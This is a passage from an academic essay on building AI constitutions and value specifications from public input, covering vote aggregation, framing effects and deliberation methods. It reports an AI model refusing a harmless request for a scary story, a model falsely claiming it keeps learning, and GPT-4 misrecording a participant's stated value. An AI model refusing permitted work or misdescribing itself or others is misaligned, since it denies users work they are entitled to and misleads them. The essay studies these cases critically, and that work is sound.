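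This argument assumes that people see the choice as one about strictness. Someone who cares most about equal treatment might want the assistant to answer everyone but prefer answering nobody to answering only adults. The yes-or-no answers do not show how many people think this way, so the developer would have to ask people to rank the policies. "Answer only adults" would beat each of the other two in a direct vote if it were the second choice of at least 161 of the 380 people who want the assistant to answer everyone and at least 161 of the 280 who want it to answer nobody.

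## Constitutions written from public input

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tests ways for the public to help govern AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The two organisations turned the answers into a constitution and used it to train a language model with constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to show who chose the frame at each step.

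### Collecting statements

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had drawn many useless submissions. The filter determines whose views count, so it is a choice about standing rather than framing.

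Participants voted on Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The researchers' choice of platform determined the form of the answers, because participants judged one statement at a time and didn't have to say which should take priority when two conflicted.

The researchers started the process with 21 seed statements of their own to show what a suitable statement looked like. Seven drew on what Huang and colleagues call the Standard constitution, which Anthropic was using for its Claude models. Some of the seed statements promoted a behaviour ("The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible") and others ruled one out ("The AI should not say racist or sexist things").

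Huang and colleagues doubt that the seeds made much difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with other statements, and five of those nine drew on the Standard constitution. But the seeds seem to have had no advantage in the vote, since somewhat under half of all statements were included too.

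Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to follow, which left 275. The average participant therefore voted on at most about one in seven of the remaining statements.

Moderation affected both how statements were worded and which ones were included. Where they could, the moderators rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything, a reason that would not apply to a system that can send emails.

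### Measuring agreement

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software grouped participants with similar voting records and found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that does. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement.

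Suppose 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement. About 88 per cent of all participants support it, but its score is 0.69. A second statement, with 86 per cent support in each group, has fewer supporters overall but a higher score, 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

The score protects minorities better than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, suggests when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement can pass only if more than 72 per cent of each group agrees with it, because multiplying by the other group's share can never raise the score. The larger group therefore cannot outvote the smaller one, although a statement can pass without the support of up to 27 per cent of either group.

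The result also depends on how the researchers divide people into groups. If they had treated all participants as a single group, the statement with 88 per cent support would have ranked above the one with 86 per cent. The software groups people by their votes, so the list of statements also affects the grouping. Ten near-copies, or clones, of a statement about free speech, for example, would give that issue more influence over who ends up in which group.

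To decide how many public statements to keep, Huang and colleagues counted 95 distinct ideas in the Standard constitution and accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. They matched the number partly because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their training method. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point for the score threshold. It was close to the median score of 0.70, so a different way of counting ideas could have added or removed several statements.

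Two opposing seed statements failed because neither had enough support across both groups. One would have put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The constitution does not settle which should come first, so something other than the vote determines how the model handles the question.

### From statements to principles

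Three people merged statements that made the same point, so that an idea would not gain weight because several participants had submitted it. Nobody voted on the merged texts. One principle, to choose the response that is most kind, honest, objective and helpful, combines three statements. If 85 per cent of people agree with each statement, as few as 70 per cent may agree with two combined, and as few as 55 per cent with all three. A merged principle can therefore have less support than each of its parts, and premise-based voting has the same weakness.

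Some nearly identical principles remained after the merging. At least seven of the final 75 concern truthfulness or accuracy, while only one concerns accessibility for people with disabilities. If training uses each principle equally often, truthfulness comes up at least seven times as often as accessibility.

Finally, the researchers rewrote each statement as an instruction for choosing between two responses. They tried to change as little as possible.

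| Statement | Principle: "Choose the response that…" |
|---|---|
| AI should be respectful | is most respectful |
| The AI should not be threatening or aggressive | is least threatening or aggressive |
| The AI should never sexually harass users | is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users |

Participants voted on general rules, but the principles are used to compare responses. Someone can agree that an AI should never threaten people without having a view on which of two threatening responses is better. The standard in the harassment rule also changed, from what the AI does to how users might see its behavior.

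### Effects on the trained model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the Standard constitution, and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on tests of language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The Standard model scored slightly higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of direct comparisons. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The reduction was relatively large for disability, which fits the principle on accessibility.

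These tests show that a different constitution can produce a different model, but they don't measure whether either model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues give some examples instead. When they asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model answered that the evidence shows it was real, which fits its principles on facts and objectivity, while the Standard model gave no view.

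In another example, the public's model was asked whether it could learn new things, and its principles seem to have conflicted. It replied that it was continuously learning and improving, which fits a principle about learning from mistakes but fits the principles about honesty less well, because its training had finished. Participants had not decided which principle should take priority, and Huang and colleagues say such trade-offs will need much more human input.

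### OpenAI's collective alignment study

For a study of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asked people to rank responses instead of voting on rules. In the study, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking.

OpenAI chose the prompts, focusing on subjects where people may disagree about the best behaviour. It generated three responses to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions, and added a fourth from its model GPT-4o. Participants could describe what they wanted in their own words, but they could rank only these four responses.

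OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that another model might rank the responses differently. For instance, the Spec's instruction to generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could mean many things in practice.

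OpenAI then turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other method, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals, and a model checked these against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that indirect signs of suicidal intent were important in one conversation, but the automated method missed this.

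OpenAI staff decided which proposals to adopt, defer or reject. They also considered the company's safety policy, practical constraints and risks that rankings of single responses would not reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### Who writes the rules

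Both exercises gave the public an advisory role. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* presents the public's constitution as an experiment and compares it with the company's in-house version. Huang and colleagues say that a small group of developers chose the in-house principles.

The public can influence OpenAI's Model Spec but cannot adopt or block a change, because OpenAI writes the document and decides how to change it. When OpenAI announced a major update in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, it was already running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It wanted to consider much broader public input in future. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company revises the Spec as it learns from use and feedback, and lists collective alignment among the ways of gathering public feedback that the company is investing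 in.

Other researchers have proposed different roles for the public. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes integrating public will with expert intelligence. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that a small number of decision-makers typically make the important choices in AI development. They argue that the public should also have a say in earlier decisions, such as whether to build a system at all, what data to train it on and what the training should optimise.

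### Positive and negative principles

More than half of the principles in the public's constitution encourage something desirable, while the Standard constitution puts more emphasis on avoiding undesirable behaviour. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied whether such differences in phrasing matter. They collected 185 principles from AI research, psychology and the statements participants had submitted to Anthropic's exercise. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, used each principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations. The researchers checked whether it chose the response people had preferred.

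The principles matched people's choices 57.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher for positive principles than for negative ones, and 5 per cent lower for principles about traits, such as being reliable, than for principles about behaviour. The differences in the match rate itself are smaller. If negative principles matched 55 per cent of the time, positive ones would match about 61 per cent of the time. The difference between traits and behaviour is about one percentage point.

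The study does not isolate the effect of rewording a principle, because the positive and negative principles also differed in content. Two of the lowest-scoring principles, for example, were against giving financial advice or the impression of medical expertise, and they may have scored badly because people prefer responses that give advice. A direct test would write each principle both ways and count how often the model's choice changed, since the "most reliable" of two responses should always be the "least unreliable" one too.

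Kyrychenko and colleagues also trained one model on 58 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution and another on 15 of them. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. The pattern was reversed in these comparisons. For the model trained on all 58 principles, eight of the ten highest win rates were for negative principles, and eight of the ten lowest were for positive ones.

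Subject matter could again explain much of the difference. Most of the high-scoring principles concerned caution or cultural sensitivity, while most of the low-scoring ones concerned ethics, rights or the good of humanity. The lowest win rate, 23 per cent, was for a negative principle about ethics. Averaged over all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained model's responses 45.5 per cent of the time, so by this measure the model followed its constitution slightly less well after training than before. But both trained models did better than the original on safety tests, such as resisting attempts to bypass their restrictions.

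### General principles and particular cases

One of the public's principles is to choose the response that is "least scary". When Huang and colleagues asked the public's model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the Standard model wrote one. Participants had never voted on whether an AI should tell a scary story to someone who asks for one.

Suppose 90 out of 100 people agree that an AI should not be scary. When asked about particular cases, 95 say it should not threaten users, but only 25 say it should refuse to tell a scary story on request, and only 20 say it should withhold frightening facts about an illness. Following the general vote leads to an AI that refuses to threaten users, tell scary stories or share frightening facts, whereas following the majority on each case leads to one that refuses only to threaten users.

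Most of the 90 may have been thinking only of threats when they agreed to the principle. They haven't contradicted themselves if they meant it to have exceptions, but the written principle omits them. Huang and colleagues recognise that people may agree on a high-level principle and disagree about how to implement it.

The level of generality can change the result even if everyone reads the principle in the same way. Suppose a rule that an assistant should answer questions about medicines covers only doses, side effects and interactions with other drugs. Of 99 people, 33 want it to answer all but questions about doses, 33 all but those about side effects, and 33 all but those about interactions. In separate votes, each kind of question wins by 66 to 33, so the assistant answers all three, but nobody votes for the general rule. The rule is equivalent to answering all three kinds, so the level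 at which people vote is a frame in the strict sense.

General wording may also explain some of the agreement in Anthropic's exercise. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation. For a typical statement, the shares of participants who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. They see this as a sign that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But the constitution includes principles that ask for the response that has "the most good qualities" or is "most acceptable". Agreement on these principles may be the shallow kind that Gabriel warned of, because neither specifies which qualities are good or what is acceptable.

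Developers need some general principles, because people cannot vote on every case in advance. General principles may also be enough for some purposes. Kyrychenko and colleagues cite research by Sandipan Kundu and others, who found that training on a few broad principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour.

OpenAI's study started from cases, so participants didn't have to endorse a principle without seeing what it implies. But a set of rankings can support many different rules. If participants prefer a frank answer about one conspiracy theory, the rule could be to give frank answers about all conspiracy theories, about all factual disputes, or only about theories that could cause harm. OpenAI concedes that deciding whether judgments of single conversations support a broader rule "is not an exact science",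 and that settling this would require asking people directly about the proposed change and its effects.

Huang and colleagues suggest collecting principles at several levels of detail, showing participants examples of how a model behaves, and asking them to judge particular cases. A developer could then see where participants' votes on general principles conflict with their more specific votes, and ask them which they want to change.

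### The model that applies the principles

Even if the public agreed on every word of a constitution, the result could depend on how the developer describes each case to the language model that applies it.

Wang and Zhang (2026) showed in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* that language models can respond strongly to how a choice is described. They asked 82 models to imagine a vote between options A and B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while anyone who chooses B survives only if at least half of people choose B. One prompt emphasised that choosing A guarantees survival, and the other that everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times.

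| Models | Chose B, prompt about individual survival | Chose B, prompt about everyone's survival |
|---|---|---|
| All 82 models | 4.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral models | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek models | 25% | 35% |
| Responses without visible reasoning | 5.4% | 81.1% |
| Responses with visible reasoning | 0.3% | 25.4% |

Every family of models moved towards B, although the change for DeepSeek was not statistically significant. The effect was much smaller in responses with visible reasoning. But the responses with and without visible reasoning may have come from different models, so the comparison does not show that reasoning caused the difference.

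Wang and Zhang tested only two prompts, and the prompts are not quite equivalent. If exactly half of people choose B, the prompt about individual survival implies that they live, while the other prompt does not cover that case. Readers also have to infer part of the outcome from each prompt. For instance, the prompt about everyone's survival does not state that people who choose A are always safe. In the disease problem, the framing effect disappeared when people read a full description of both outcomes, and the same might happen here.

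Wang and Zhang call their study observational because it cannot show why some model families are more sensitive than others. Their comparison of the two prompts is more reliable, since every model received both. But voting about survival differs from applying a constitution, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested decisions closer to those a constitution requires. They built 24,070 scenarios involving moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. After a model had chosen between two options, they presented the same facts again in a description designed to favour the other option. The model changed its decision 28.6 per cent of the time on average. They also tried paraphrases that favoured neither option. The table averages their results for three small models.

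| How the new description favours the other option | Decisions changed | Decisions changed by plain paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasises values that support it | 41% | 20% |
| Describes its effects as immediate and those of the model's choice as long-term | 30% | 20% |
| Describes it more vividly | 13% | 15% |

Plain paraphrases changed about 18 per cent of decisions overall. Much of the 28.6 per cent therefore reflects instability under any rewording. Vivid descriptions had no more effect than paraphrases. Descriptions that emphasised values had about twice the effect, but some of them may have changed the facts as well as the framing. One turns a post containing harmful ideology into a contested idea that raises an open debate, and a careful judge could treat those as different facts.

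Existing remedies, such as adding instructions to the prompt, failed to reduce this sensitivity and could make it worse. Hwang and colleagues therefore developed VALIGN, which adjusts a model's internal calculations while it decides. VALIGN gives the model a stable set of values to refer to, steers it towards decisions consistent with those values, and removes signals associated with immediacy and vividness. It reduced changes of decision for all three kinds of description and in every model tested.

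A judge for a public constitution needs to be accurate as well as consistent. VALIGN steers a model towards decisions that fit the model's own values. If those values differ from the public's, the model could misapply a principle in the same way however a case is described. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the model's decisions on particular cases with those of the people who voted for the principle.

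## Deliberation and reasons as inputs

A defender of aggregation can accept that framing changes votes and ratings, but blame this on how little information the answers contain rather than on the idea of combining them. A vote, for example, doesn't include the voter's reasons. If developers collected those reasons, or let people discuss a question before answering it, the results might depend less on the question's wording.

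### More information than rankings

Sen made a similar diagnosis of Arrow's theorem in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), arguing that rankings contain too little information for many social decisions. Rankings show the order in which each person prefers the options, but not how well off one person is compared with another. Arrow excluded such comparisons because most economists of the 1940s thought they were meaningless.

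In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben prefer policy x, and Carla prefers policy y. If x would leave Carla worse off than anyone would be under y, a group that gives priority to the worst-off person should choose y. If Carla would be far better off than the other two under either policy, the same group should choose x. Each person ranks the policies the same way in both cases, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result in both.

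Sen reports that allowing such comparisons removes Arrow's impossibility. It is enough to know who is better off than whom, without knowing by how much. For example, a group could rank options by how well off the worst-off person is under each. This rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for levels of well-being:

- It works for any pattern of levels and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone is better off under x than under y, so is the worst-off person.
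- No one person always decides, because different people can be worst off.
- The order of x and y depends only on people's levels under x and y.

Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if those strengths cannot be compared between people.

Comparisons of welfare between people need not be exact. Sen's example is that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, rather than how happy they are, because people can adapt to deprivation.

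The wording of a ballot would not affect some of this information. A person's income is the same whether a survey describes a policy in terms of lives saved or lives lost. But if the extra information comes from people's own reports, the wording of the questions matters. Someone must also decide which facts to compare, and many questions about AI, such as how an assistant should discuss religion, are not mainly about who is worse off.

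*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that use both people's preferences and the options each person finds acceptable. Under one of these rules, a group can block an option that all its members find unacceptable if they also all prefer a large enough share of the options to it. That share must exceed one minus the group's share of the population.

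Suppose 30 people out of 100 rank 8 of 10 possible AI replies above a reply called c. If all 30 find c unacceptable, they can block it even if the other 70 people accept it, because they prefer 80 per cent of the replies to c and need more than 70 per cent. If 10 of the 30 find c acceptable, with everyone's ranking unchanged, the remaining 20 cannot block it, because they would need to prefer more than 80 per cent of the replies to it. Asking people which replies are acceptable makes a useful distinction, but a developer could word the question as "which replies should we allow?" or "which replies should we forbid?", and people might accept different replies depending on the wording.

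### Drawing out values in conversation

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try to collect the reasons behind people's preferences. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. A person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend may want it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because being open matters only as a means.

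They object to voting on values because different values suit different situations, and because people's values can improve. A vote would favour whatever is already popular. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts with a question that a user might put to a chatbot and has four stages:

1. GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks about choices they have made, or about people they admire, to find out what they pay attention to when choosing.
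2. GPT-4 summarises the answers on a "values card", which lists the things someone with that value pays attention to. It also merges cards that seem to express the same value.
3. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Participants say whether the person in each story became wiser.
4. If a majority say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.

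In this method, one value is wiser than another if a person who adopts the first no longer needs the second. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it with something else. When asked about a child who would not do his homework, participants judged sparking curiosity to be wiser than instilling discipline, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because each seemed important in its own way.

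The researchers use PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, to find the leading values for each context. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, C and D, and judge E wiser than A. Three arrows point to A and one points to E, so A would rank first if arrows were simply counted. With PageRank's usual settings, however, E scores 38 per cent, A scores 34 and the others score about 9 each, because much of A's score counts towards E's. This ranking is reasonable only if people who consider A wiser than B, and E wiser than A, would also consider E wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption needs more research.

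They tried the method with 500 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions:

- A Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a 10-year-old, who plays on his computer instead of doing homework, "behave properly".
- A user asks what weapons "the Jan 6th rioters" used.

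Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent produced a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. In a follow-up survey, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented. After seeing where their own value had ended up in the graph, 89 per cent considered its position fair.

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises on Polis, the platform used for Collective Constitutional AI, with 300 people in each. Participants in the moral graph study answered every relevant follow-up question more favourably than the Polis participants did. A long conversation about what someone cares about may be more satisfying than a series of votes, regardless of how good the result is. People might also have approved just as strongly of a different graph produced by a different opening question.

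The study offers some evidence that the method can recognise relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of these (22 per cent). This value rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. The result is promising but concerns only one value and one question. The researchers left training a model on the graph to later work, so the study did not test how a model with these values would behave.

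### Framing choices in the moral graph

The opening questions contain assumptions. "How can I make him behave properly?" treats the homework problem as one of obedience, and "rioters" is a negative label for the people whose weapons the user asks about. A developer could instead ask what weapons people carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Klingefjord and colleagues used one wording of each question, so their study does not show whether another wording would have produced a different graph.

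They tested whether values from one question also suited the others. Participants chose values from their own question 38.2 per cent of the time and values from other questions 38.3 per cent of the time, so the cards do not seem closely tied to the question that prompted them. But a value that seems wise for several questions can still rank highly because of how one of them was worded.

Framing can also enter through the contexts. A language model writes a short description of each context, and a developer who used the graph would have a model match each conversation to one of these descriptions. A message from a frightened believer could match "advising someone in distress" or "advising someone about their faith". The two contexts might have different leading values, so the choice of description could change the reply.

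The interviewer can also influence what ends up on a card. One participant began by saying that abortion is murder, and GPT-4 later proposed a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant agreed only for Christians, because helping a Muslim or a Buddhist do so would violate the participant's own faith. GPT-4 asked twice more whether the card was acceptable, the second time limiting the question to the participant's own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant replied, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 then thanked them for their value, and the published transcript contains no revised card. GPT-4 had turned a demand about what is true into a more tolerant principle that the participant had explicitly rejected.

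An interviewer could avoid this mistake by recording the restriction. The influence of the stories would be harder to remove, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of value seem a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method vulnerable to the model's biases, and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by giving one random group a story about someone moving from discipline to curiosity, and another group an equally persuasive story about the reverse. If majorities in both groups saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would depend on which story the developer used.

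The choice of pairs matters too. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, though many concern unrelated subjects, and the graph has arrows for at most 100 pairs. In the example with five values, E comes first only because participants compared it with A. If GPT-4 had not written the story linking the two, A would have come first.

### Discussion and counter-frames

Discussion with other people may protect against framing better than an interview, because other participants can raise considerations that the original wording left out. James Druckman tested this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004). Some participants read one version of a problem, such as the one about lives saved, and answered alone. Others also read the opposite version, or discussed the problem in a small group. Framing effects shrank and often disappeared when participants saw both versions or talked with people who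 had read the other one. Discussion protected less reliably against framing in groups where everyone had read the same version.

The difference between the groups suggests that hearing the other description is an important reason discussion works. This fits Druckman's earlier finding that the framing effect in the disease problem disappeared when people read both the number of lives saved and the number of deaths. A developer who gives every discussion group the same opening question may therefore miss much of the benefit. It would be better to give the members of each group different wordings of the question and ask them to explain their answers to one another.

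This remedy works best when the developer knows the competing wordings. There is no complete list of ways to ask how an assistant should talk about abortion, so a group might never hear the wording that would have changed its mind.

### What a shared ordering settles

Deliberation could also make cycles in majority voting less likely. People who discuss a problem may still disagree about the best option, but come to agree on what the disagreement is about. If they come to place the options along the same line, their preferences may be "single-peaked", the condition in Black's result that rules out cycles.

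Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea in 2013 with data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a random sample of the public answers a survey, discusses the subject with balanced briefing materials, and answers again. They found that preferences were closer to single-peaked after deliberation, especially on less familiar issues. This was not simply because people came to agree on the best option.

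A shared line prevents cycles, but the choice of line can determine the winner. Suppose 100 people choose how an assistant should respond when a user asks for its opinion on a political question. It can decline to answer, present both sides, or give an opinion. If they mainly discuss how much influence an AI should have, they place "both sides" between declining and giving an opinion. If they mainly discuss candour, they see "both sides" as the least candid response, because the assistant seems to answer while hiding its view, and they place an open refusal in the middle.

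| Number of people | Ranking after discussing influence | Ranking after discussing candour |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | Decline, both sides, opinion | Decline, both sides, opinion |
| 25 | Both sides, decline, opinion | Both sides, decline, opinion |
| 40 | Opinion, both sides, decline | Opinion, decline, both sides |

After the discussion of influence, "both sides" beats declining by 65 to 35 and giving an opinion by 60 to 40. After the discussion of candour, declining beats "both sides" by 75 to 25 and giving an opinion by 60 to 40. Neither discussion leads to a cycle. Each person's favourite is the same after either discussion, but the winner changes because 40 people have a different second choice.

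The two discussions supply different reasons, and people may be right to respond to them, so a difference between their decisions is not strictly framing dependence. But whoever writes the briefing materials or the opening question can influence which reasons come up. If a developer finds no cycle in the group's preferences after deliberation, those preferences are coherent, but another discussion might still have led to a different decision.

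Some disagreements do not fit on a line at all. Sen gives the example of dividing a cake when each person wants the largest possible share. Suppose three people consider three divisions:

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Third | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Persons 2 and 3 prefer the second division to the first, persons 1 and 3 prefer the third to the second, and persons 1 and 2 prefer the first to the third. Discussion will remove this cycle only if it leads some of them to care about something besides their own share, such as fairness.

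### Generating options from people's views

In the example about political opinions, the developer also chose the three options. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose drawing the options from what participants write. They point to the Brexit referendum, where British voters could choose only to remain in the European Union or leave it, although many might have preferred something in between. A language model can draft such intermediate options and predict how people would rate them.

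Their method turns a large set of written opinions into a short list of statements, called a slate, that represents the participants in proportion. For example, if 100 people are to have five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method repeats three steps until it has all five:

1. Among the people who do not yet have a statement, find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
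2. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest.
3. Set those people aside.

The resulting slate has a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. If the slate has k statements for n people, then for any rating θ, no group of at least n/k people would all rate the same alternative statement θ or higher while all rating their assigned statements below θ.

Suppose 20 people would all rate some statement at least 5, but all rate their assigned statements below 5. At the start of the first round in which any of them received a statement, all 20 were still waiting, so at least one available statement had a 20th-highest rating of 5 or more. The method picks the statement for which this rating is highest, so everyone who received a statement in that round rated it at least 5. That group includes at least one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

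This protects a group according to its size, not the number of comments it submits. Adding near-copies of an opinion therefore gives no advantage, though it can under the Borda rule.

The guarantee assumes that the language model predicts every rating correctly, always finds the best statement, and can consider enough people at once. If the model can consider the views of only 16 people at a time, no method can guarantee proportional representation for 100 people with five statements. Fish and colleagues prove that if opinions have some structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size need not grow with the population.

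A trial in August 2024 applied the method to opinions about abortion policy. A sample of 100 US residents answered open questions and rated five example statements. GPT-4o then predicted people's ratings and drafted new statements. On ratings withheld from it, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time.

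A second sample of 100 people rated the final slate and a slate that GPT-4o had written in a single step from the same opinions. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating.

| | Slate from the method | Slate written in a single step |
|---|---|---|
| View captured "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 people | 78 people |
| View captured less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
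| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest number who preferred the same statement on the other slate to their own | 6 people | 12 people |

A violation of the guarantee requires a group of 20, so this comparison showed none on either slate. It could not rule one out, because people rated only ten statements. The new method did somewhat better on every measure, but the simple request to GPT-4o also worked well.

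Three of the five statements in the slate favoured abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with it but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. The slate would give a developer a good picture of public opinion, but because it represents the disagreement without settling it, the developer would need another rule to decide how an assistant should act.

Like the moral graph study, this one used a single set of opening questions, so it did not test the effect of rewording them. One question asked whether abortion should be legal or illegal, which might lead people to write more about law than about support for mothers, for example. The guarantee does not protect against this effect, because it applies to whatever ratings people give. Suppose 24 people would rate a statement "exceptional" after one opening question, but only 16 would after an equivalent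 one. The guarantee protects groups of at least 20, so it would cover these people only if they were asked the first question.

Before a group uses a slate for important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend that participants vote on one another's statements as well as the slate, and that the group adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a violation. A developer could adapt this check to test for framing effects by giving two random groups different opening questions, generating a slate from each, and having both groups rate both slates. If 20 or more people in the first group would all be better served by the same statement from the second group's slate, the opening question could have made a difference. The developer would also need to generate several slates from the same question, because GPT-4o's drafts vary between attempts.

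Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a sequel to the first paper, introduces a system called PROSE. The paper extends the guarantees to language models that give only approximately correct answers, and to slates with a limit on their total length. Neither extension concerns the wording of the opening question.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a system for finding one statement that a whole group can support. Participants write their opinions, and a language model drafts several group statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Participants then criticise the chosen draft, and the system uses their comments to revise it.

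Markus Schulze devised the voting rule. If one draft beats every other by a majority, it wins. If there is a cycle, the rule compares chains of majority victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. The rule is also independent of clones, which is useful when a language model may produce several drafts that say nearly the same thing.

According to Fish and colleagues, participants preferred the system's statements to those that human mediators proposed. They also describe an earlier system by Bakker and colleagues (2022), on which Tessler worked. It served groups of up to five people, who each had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words. The researchers discarded a third of the participants because their ratings were too inconsistent. Excluding them makes it easier to measure whether people like a statement, but it may also remove the people whose answers depend most on how the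 question is asked.

The comparison with human mediators shows that the system drafts statements well, but it does not show that the statements would stay much the same if the opening question were reworded. Both the system and the mediators worked from opinions that people gave in response to the same question. If one wording leads 60 per cent of people to support a policy and another leads 40 per cent to support it, a skilled mediator could bring the first group close to agreement for the policy and the second close to agreement against it. The wording would then have a larger effect than it had before mediation.

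Researchers could test this by randomly assigning equivalent versions of the opening question to many groups and comparing the final statements. In some groups, everyone would read the same version, and in others, members would read different ones. If Druckman's results carry over, the mixed groups should reach similar statements more often. Having each group rate the other groups' statements would help distinguish real differences in values from different wordings of the same view.

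## Whether a specification of values must be independent of the frame

The first premise of the argument from framing is that aggregation specifies values only if the result does not depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent frames. By this standard, aggregation fails if groups endorse different statements when a developer rewords the opening question. Defenders of aggregation could reject the premise instead of trying to make the result independent of the frame.

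### Why independence matters

In the vote on the health assistant, support for direct answers differed by 21 points between the two texts. If wording had as large an effect on other questions, whoever chose the text could decide any question with average support between about 40 and 60 per cent. Anyone who knew which text the developer had used could predict the result of such a vote without knowing what the public thinks, so the result would be poor evidence of public opinion.

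Most wordings probably have less influence. After McDonald and colleagues allowed for missing studies, the average effect on moral judgments was equivalent to moving a close vote from about 45 to 55 per cent. Suppose a developer needs majority decisions on 20 questions, with average support spread evenly from 20 to 80 per cent. An effect of that size would let whoever chose the wording decide the roughly three questions on which the public is most evenly divided.

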